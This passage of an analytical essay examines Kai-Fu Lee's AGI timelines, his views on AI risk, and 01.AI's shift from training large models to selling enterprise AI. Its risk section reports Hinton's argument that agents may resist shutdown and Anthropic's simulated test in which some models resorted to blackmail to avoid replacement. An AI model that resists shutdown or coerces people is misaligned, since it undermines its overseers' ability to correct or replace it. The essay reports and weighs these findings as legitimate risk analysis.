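Lee gave his most direct account of his mistake at The Economic Club of New York in February 2024. He had found it "inconceivable" that AGI could emerge from teaching a model to predict the next word of the world's text. "I thought five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed," he said. In 2018 he had put the number at 10 to 20, and in 2021 at a dozen. Although he remembered his error as smaller than it was, evidence had really changed his mind.

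Judged by the 2020 list of six intellectual abilities, AGI went from many decades away to largely achieved within about six years. Lee could bring the date forward without weakening that definition because the models had changed.

The result is different if AGI must match people in every way, as in *AI 2041*. In August 2026 Lee still said that AI could never have come up with the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT on its own, and that it could never replace the trust and care between people. In 2019, human love and compassion were his reason for thinking AGI might never come. He seems to believe much the same now, but he no longer counts those qualities as part of AGI.

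New evidence therefore explains most of the shift in Lee's forecast from "many decades" to about 2030. The weaker definition explains why Lee dropped "possibly never", and how he could say in 2023 that AGI had already arrived by some measures and a year later put it around 2030.

His view of creativity is less clear. He told Mitchell in 2025 that AI would do Nobel-level work within three or four years, according to the interview's summary. If such work needs intuition and creativity, Lee expects AI to have a "right brain" by about 2029. Otherwise, the "right brain" matters less to science than his 2026 remarks imply. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis already counts against the idea that AI cannot be creative.

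### How other forecasters compare

Current forecasts fall on both sides of Lee's date, partly because they concern different milestones. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This standard is much higher than Lee's, since a system that met it would also beat 90 percent of people at 90 percent of tasks. The forecast therefore implies at least as high a chance of reaching Lee's milestone before 2028, which makes his "around 2030" late by the group's standards.

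By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives later dates. Its milestone was AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting contests, said 2047. This milestone is much stricter than Lee's, although his definition also uses the figure 90, twice. The institute compares AI with strong professionals instead of people in general, and a single occupation can delay its date, whereas Lee allows AI to fail at a tenth of all tasks. Someone could therefore accept both 2030 for Lee's milestone and 2050 for the institute's. The panel also answered in April and May, before the mathematical results of the autumn.

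Lee gave no probability with his date, so it is unclear whether he meant an even chance by 2030 or something closer to certainty.

### Misuse, job loss and loss of control

In 2020 Lee told Project Syndicate that AGI was "overhyped and creates unnecessary fear", and that self-driving cars would not wake up and band together into a superintelligence. By 2023 he was warning TIME that people might use powerful AI to create weapons or to manipulate others with misinformation. The next year in New York he added biological weapons, evasion of airport security, rigged elections and deepfakes to the list of possible misuses. At TED AI, he said that human misuse of AGI worried him more than machines becoming self-aware.

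Job loss has worried him throughout. In 2017 he told CNBC that AI would probably replace half of human jobs, and he later said this would happen within ten years. That was bolder than his 60 Minutes forecast of about 40 percent in 15 years. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 he called the 50 percent prediction "uncannily accurate". In New York he was most concerned about poorer countries with many routine workers and no AI companies to tax.

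Lee's remedies for misuse are mostly conventional. In a June 2025 television interview, published as Chan (2025), *Lee: Attracting Entrepreneurship around AI Most Important for HK*, he said that AI companies should make their models refuse harmful questions, such as how to build a biological weapon. He also said that courts should apply existing laws on fraud and violence, perhaps with harsher sentences for criminals who use AI. He had told the New York audience that he did not trust companies to regulate themselves voluntarily, because greed would lead them to rationalise their actions. He favoured self-regulation that governments require and can measure.

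The first of these remedies conflicts with his support for open models, because anyone who can download a model's parameters can retrain it to answer the questions its developer made it refuse. When his interviewer in New York raised bioweapons, Lee replied that closed models might be more dangerous, since fewer people understand them, and that open ones let the well-intentioned majority help with defence. He compared open models to Linux, the open-source operating system. The comparison is weak on this point because programmers can repair a flaw in Linux and send out an update, but nobody can recall a dangerous model from the computers of people who want to keep it. Lee also had a commercial interest in open models, since 01.AI had released some.

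Lee has spoken briefly about loss of control. In New York he called existential threats from AI "legitimate problems" before setting them aside to talk about business. He also said he would favour a six-month pause in development if anyone could enforce it and detect violations, but he thought both were impossible because AI has no equivalent of fissile material. That is a good argument against trying to stop all AI research, but a weaker one against limiting the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of specialised chips in a few very large data centres.

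Lee ranks misuse first mainly because he sees AI as a tool. He told Chan that it had no self-awareness or desires, and that a chatbot answering a question was currently no different from Excel working out his monthly income statement. He thought AI was unlikely to become evil in the short to medium term.

The strongest objection is that loss of control requires neither self-awareness nor malice. In a July 2025 speech in Shanghai, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI agents would want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, as reported in Jin and Qian (2025), *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. An agent cannot finish its task once it is switched off, so it can have a reason to resist shutdown without feeling anything. By comparing misuse only with self-aware machines, Lee leaves out the kind of loss of control that most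 worries researchers. *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) provides some evidence that it can happen. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, and some of them resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. Anthropic had built the scenarios to leave few other options, and it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

Lee's best reply is that misuse is already happening, whereas a takeover would need much more capable systems. That is a good reason to deal with misuse first, but his own forecasts have weakened the argument. When he thought AGI was at least thirty years away, he could leave loss of control to later researchers. If AGI comes around 2030, the "short to medium term" in which he feels safe may last only a few years. The comparison with Excel is also out of date for the agents that 01.AI now sells, which carry out work on their own.

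Lee returned to the problem in February 2026, in his own summary of a public conversation (Lee, 2026, *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee*). He mentioned Hinton's fear of runaway AI and recommended safety engineering "instead of lingering in fear". He named two methods, explainability (working out why a model does what it does) and sandboxes (closed environments where a system cannot affect anything outside). Both would help, but sandboxes are hard to combine with his business plans. An agent that helps run a company needs access to its data and systems, and every permission the company grants makes the sandbox less secure.

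In September 2026 Lee told a trade fair that AI was moving from giving answers to carrying out tasks and helping with decisions, and that it could not bear responsibility, according to IT之家's *李开复：AI 没有办法承担责任* (2026). A few weeks earlier he had advised people to become someone accountable whom others would trust to manage AI. Accountability gives a person a strong reason to supervise an agent carefully, but not the means to stop one that has learned to avoid supervision.

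## Why 01.AI stopped training the largest models

On 2 January 2025, 01.AI and Alibaba's cloud business announced a joint laboratory for industrial AI models. Within a week, Lee confirmed that most of the people who trained 01.AI's models were moving to Alibaba, and that 01.AI would no longer try to build the largest models. A month earlier, he had told a conference that AGI was likely within about seven years.

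### How the retreat happened

01.AI made the decision long before announcing it. In May 2024, the company was planning Yi-X-Large, a bigger version of its flagship Yi-Large. That month Huang Wenhao told reporters that 01.AI would always pursue larger models, according to Wenxuecity. Lee added that he wanted the best Chinese model at every size. By the end of June the company had dropped Yi-X-Large, Lee later told LatePost in the interview that Wallstreetcn translated. Yi-Large had turned out to be neither fast nor cheap, and Lee had to choose between using more chips for a bigger model and building a company that made money. Huang left for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in August.

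In October, after he had given up training the largest models, Lee promised never to abandon pretraining. The promise was about pretraining in general, though, and Yi-Lightning, which he launched that day, was a pretrained model.

Accounts conflict about what happened in December. In mid-December, 01.AI told its pretraining and infrastructure teams about the change. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported that 01.AI laid off both teams entirely, including staff in Silicon Valley, and that Alibaba then offered them jobs. Wu and Lu (2025) of the news outlet Yicai cited sources who said that Alibaba Cloud had agreed on a price for a team of about 60. Lee denied on WeChat that 01.AI was selling its pretraining team, its infrastructure or its computing resources.

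The denial does not rule out a payment connected with the staff. When LatePost asked whether Alibaba was paying anything, Lee would not give details and said only that it was not buying the company's assets. The news outlet 界面新闻 (Jiemian) reported that some employees had simply changed jobs, and a person familiar with the matter told it that the moves were partly meant to give 01.AI's investor something in return for its money. When 36Kr asked whether employees could have chosen to stay, Lee declined to answer.

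He also denied selling Alibaba any GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI training. "We don't own GPUs, so it's impossible for us to sell them," he said in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, an English version of the 36Kr interview. His statement is hard to reconcile with the Nvidia chips that 01.AI had borrowed money to stockpile in 2023. He may have been counting rented capacity as a stockpile. In 企业家杂志's *放弃热门通用大模型，李开复 65 岁二次创业，道出 AI 行业真相* (2026), he recalled that Alibaba had helped a good deal when 01.AI needed many GPUs.

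01.AI kept a small training team. Lee said it would go on pretraining models no larger than Yi-Lightning and was working on a second version. But he added that no company should cling to pretraining once its own models were no better than open ones.

### The cost of staying in

Lee told LatePost that 01.AI stopped training the largest models because only large companies could keep developing them, the scaling law was slowing down, and AI companies now had to show that they could earn money.

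The first and third reasons belong together, because whether a cost is too high depends on revenue or on how long investors will wait. Lee gave the example of a company that spends $200 to $300 million a year to run 5,000 or 10,000 chips. Those were not 01.AI's own costs. At the launch of Yi-Lightning, TMTPost reported that, by Lee's account, 01.AI's pretraining had used 2,000 GPUs for a month and a half and cost just over $3 million. That is about $1.40 per chip per hour, well below the rate in his example, so the table shows both. 01.AI's revenue was about $14 million in 2024 and about $35 million in 2025.

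| Chips running all year | Rate per chip-hour | Annual cost | Multiple of 2024 revenue | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, Lee's example | about $4.60 | $200 million | 14 | 6 |
| 10,000, Lee's example | about $3.40 | $300 million | 21 | 9 |
| 5,000, at the Yi-Lightning rate | about $1.40 | $60 million | 4 | 2 |
| 10,000, at the Yi-Lightning rate | about $1.40 | $120 million | 9 | 3 |

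Even at the cheaper rate, the chips alone would have cost several times what the company earned in 2024. At the higher rate, one year's chips could have used up the whole $250 million funding round that 01.AI was completing that spring. Lee told LatePost that a start-up could not justify itself with losses of five, ten or twenty times its revenue, and should treat chips as an ordinary business expense, like computers or travel.

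That rule is stricter than the one many AI companies follow. By Lee's figures, OpenAI spent $7 billion in 2024 and made a massive loss, but its investors kept funding it. 01.AI could not pay for the largest models out of revenue, and Lee thought it could not pay for them with investors' money either, since Chinese start-ups raised far less than American ones and also had trouble getting chips.

### What was slowing down

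The simplest form of the scaling law is prediction error = a × C^(−b), where C is the total computing used in training and a and b are measured constants. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that b was about 0.05 for language models. Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the error by about 11 percent, and cutting the remaining error by another 11 percent takes another tenfold increase. Because diminishing returns are part of the law, they don't show that it is failing.

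As his main example, Lee told LatePost that going from one chip to ten gives the value of 9.5 chips, but going from 100,000 to 1 million may give the value of only 300,000. He explained to Sun's outlet TMTPost in December 2024 that value is lost because chips training one model together must keep exchanging data, and the more chips there are, the more time they spend transmitting data instead of calculating.

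Lee's numbers can be used to separate the effect of the scaling law from the effect of getting less computing out of each chip. If ten times as many chips deliver only three times as much computing, the error falls by about 5 percent, instead of the 11 percent expected from ten times as much computing. The scaling law is the same in both cases, but each unit of computing costs more than three times as much in the first.

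Lee's other point, that text is running short, does concern the scaling law itself. Error falls as the law predicts only if the training data grows along with the model, and the supply of text was growing much more slowly than computing power. Developers can use models to generate more text, but Lee thought it could not completely replace text written by people.

Transmission losses were not much of a problem for 01.AI, though. It had trained on 2,000 chips, and even a cluster of 10,000 would have been far smaller than those in which Lee expected severe losses. If anything, the losses should have encouraged him, because a rival that spends ten times as much for three times the computing is easier to keep up with. Falling returns are a good reason for a very large company to hesitate over its next cluster, but they mattered to 01.AI mostly because they made money harder to raise.

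### Teacher models

Lee still thought the largest models were worth training. He saw them mainly as teacher models, whose output developers use to train smaller and cheaper ones. A teacher model can label training examples for the smaller model. It can also write new examples, which helps once the smaller model has stopped improving on the real data available.

In the stricter form of this technique, called distillation, the small model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives each possible next word. Ordinary text shows only that "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a more likely mistake than "banana", so the small model learns more from each sentence.

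The approach makes commercial sense because a company trains the teacher once but runs the student for every customer. Lee had heard, and believed, that Anthropic kept Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest model at the time, in-house as a teacher. Anthropic has since sold several newer Opus models, so keeping the teacher private did not become a general rule.

01.AI could not afford to train its own large model to teach its smaller ones. Under the joint laboratory plan, Alibaba would train the giant models and 01.AI would use them to help build small ones. Lee asked LatePost whether anyone needed to rebuild Android to create a great phone app. But the arrangement gave 01.AI an advantage only while good teacher models were scarce, and they stopped being scarce before the month ended.

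### Whether Lee had lost faith in scaling

Lee told LatePost that it had taken only a year to go from believing in the scaling law to doubting it. In the same week, apparently on the same day, he told 36Kr that the decision to stop training the largest models "doesn't stem from doubt about scaling laws".

Most of the contradiction disappears if Lee's "doubt" was about the return on investment. He told LatePost that more computing and data still brought progress, but not enough to match the investment. He denied to 36Kr that larger models had stopped improving. Jiemian's Chinese version of the remark supports this reading, because in it he goes on to say that 01.AI was leaving the largest models to those able to pursue the scaling law.

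The dates support it too. By Lee's account, 01.AI dropped Yi-X-Large in May or June 2024 but noticed the diminishing returns only in September and October. They therefore cannot have caused that decision, though they may have made it easier to decide later to send the teams to Alibaba. Lee has also said less about diminishing returns in his later explanations. In June 2026 he told Huxiu (*对话李开复*, 2026) that base models, the general models on which others build, were a "resource war", and that he had asked himself how much money first place would take and how likely he was to win it. A few weeks later he told 企业家杂志 that 01.AI had given up AGI because it saw no chance of winning as computing costs soared.

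Lee meant that the company had given up building AGI. In a speech to staff in May 2026, printed in Huxiu's *李开复内部讲话* (2026), he still said that AGI would reshape every industry and that the company's vision was to make it accessible and beneficial to everyone.

### After DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, 18 days after the laboratory announcement, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones. DeepSeek also published several smaller models that it had trained on R1's output, which strongly supported what Lee had said about teachers. Because R1's weights were open, anyone could now download it for free and use it as a teacher.

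DeepSeek is harder to reconcile with Lee's claim that only large companies could compete. It had reported that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, took about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million. Lee's figures for 01.AI's pretraining come to about 2.2 million chip-hours. The chips may have differed, and neither figure covers staff or failed experiments, but 01.AI could clearly have managed one run of that size. It lacked the money to keep experimenting for years without revenue. DeepSeek had that money, though it was not a technology giant. Lee told Bloomberg in March that its founder could fund it at its current level indefinitely.

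By then the condition he had put on pretraining was close to being met. In the same interview, according to 01.AI's full transcript, he said that the company had decided to "really bet on DeepSeek", and he presented a platform that connected DeepSeek's models to corporate databases. 01.AI had given up the largest models before DeepSeek released R1, and it stopped building general models of any size afterward. Accounts that date the whole retreat to DeepSeek, such as The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, combine these two steps.

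Lee also guessed in that interview that DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps a fourth developer would be left in China. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) added that he thought the United States might have four: xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He reasoned that in most markets the winner makes a great deal of money, the runner-up breaks even and everyone else fails. He said that investors had already moved on to applications and that "nobody wants to fund pioneer models", meaning the most advanced and expensive ones.

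The claim about investors was wrong. TechNode counted six leading Chinese start-ups at the time, and none of them was on Lee's list. Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun went on training large models. Only Baichuan, which turned to medicine, retreated as 01.AI did. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in early 2026, and each came to be worth more than RMB 100 billion (about $14 billion). Estimates of Moonshot's value in July ranged from $30 billion, in The Next Web, to RMB 330 billion (about $45 billion), in Huxiu's *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？* (2026). That month Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models on some benchmarks and passed them on others, according to 硅谷101, a Chinese technology programme.

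Lee's forecast can still come true, because he gave no date and highly valued companies can still be unprofitable. But late in 2026 at least seven Chinese companies were still competing, and 01.AI was building products on Zhipu's GLM models, though Lee had not expected Zhipu to survive.

Lee's decision to stop training the largest models looks better than his forecast of how long investors would back Chinese model builders. They backed 01.AI's rivals for longer than he expected, but 01.AI could not have continued on his terms, which were to pay for chips out of revenue. It is less clear whether investors would have backed 01.AI, because it had lost its head of pretraining by August 2024 and its Yi-Lightning model was roughly level with a five-month-old American model.

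### Selling AI to companies and governments

01.AI now adapts the language models DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and GLM for companies and governments. Lee compares 01.AI with Palantir, an American company whose software combines an organisation's scattered data to help its leaders make decisions. He told Huxiu that a language model is like a brilliant new graduate who knows nothing about the firm. To be useful, the model needs what Palantir calls an ontology, a map of who reports to whom, which data matter and who decides what.

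Lee sells mostly to chief executives, in person. He said he had met more than a hundred in a year and that 10 to 15 percent became customers. Clients include the city governments of Wuhan and Neijiang. A joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group uses AI to help chicken farms produce more eggs. About half the business is outside China, although Lee had told LatePost in January 2025 that 01.AI did no foreign enterprise work.

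At one point early on, a third of the desks were empty, and a friend advised Lee to cut the staff to ten and live off the remaining cash for a decade or more. Orders then grew to RMB 500 million in 2025, of which RMB 250 million became audited revenue that year. Huxiu reported that orders had passed RMB 1.5 billion by May 2026, but in the speech it printed, Lee gave RMB 1.5 to 2 billion as the target for the whole year, so it is uncertain how much customers had already signed. If half of RMB 1.5 billion became revenue, as in 2025, that revenue would be about $105 million. Lee expected the company to break even in one quarter of 2027.

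Huxiu's *曾经最像“中国OpenAI”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (2026) warned that a few large government and corporate clients account for most of the orders and that custom projects tend to outgrow their budgets. The second risk is awkward for Lee, who had blamed the AI 1.0 companies' losses on customising work for every client and was still steering 01.AI away from one-off projects in January 2025. He now argues that AI has made customisation cheap, because his engineers can turn a demonstration into a working product in between a day and two months. Nearly half of the orders are reportedly annual subscriptions, which is some evidence for his view, but renewals secured without his personal involvement would be better evidence.

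In September 2026, 01.AI's public platform stopped offering model trials and access for developers, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). In October the company announced an investment of hundreds of millions of RMB from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, where it is setting up its headquarters. It is also raising money from other investors before a Hong Kong listing planned for 2027.

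Lee said in November 2026 that "Chinese companies are born to make money" and that winning the race to AGI mattered less to them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). 01.AI now fits that description, but in January 2025 Lee had told 36Kr that the company first focused on AGI, and that this was how it had attracted its best engineers.
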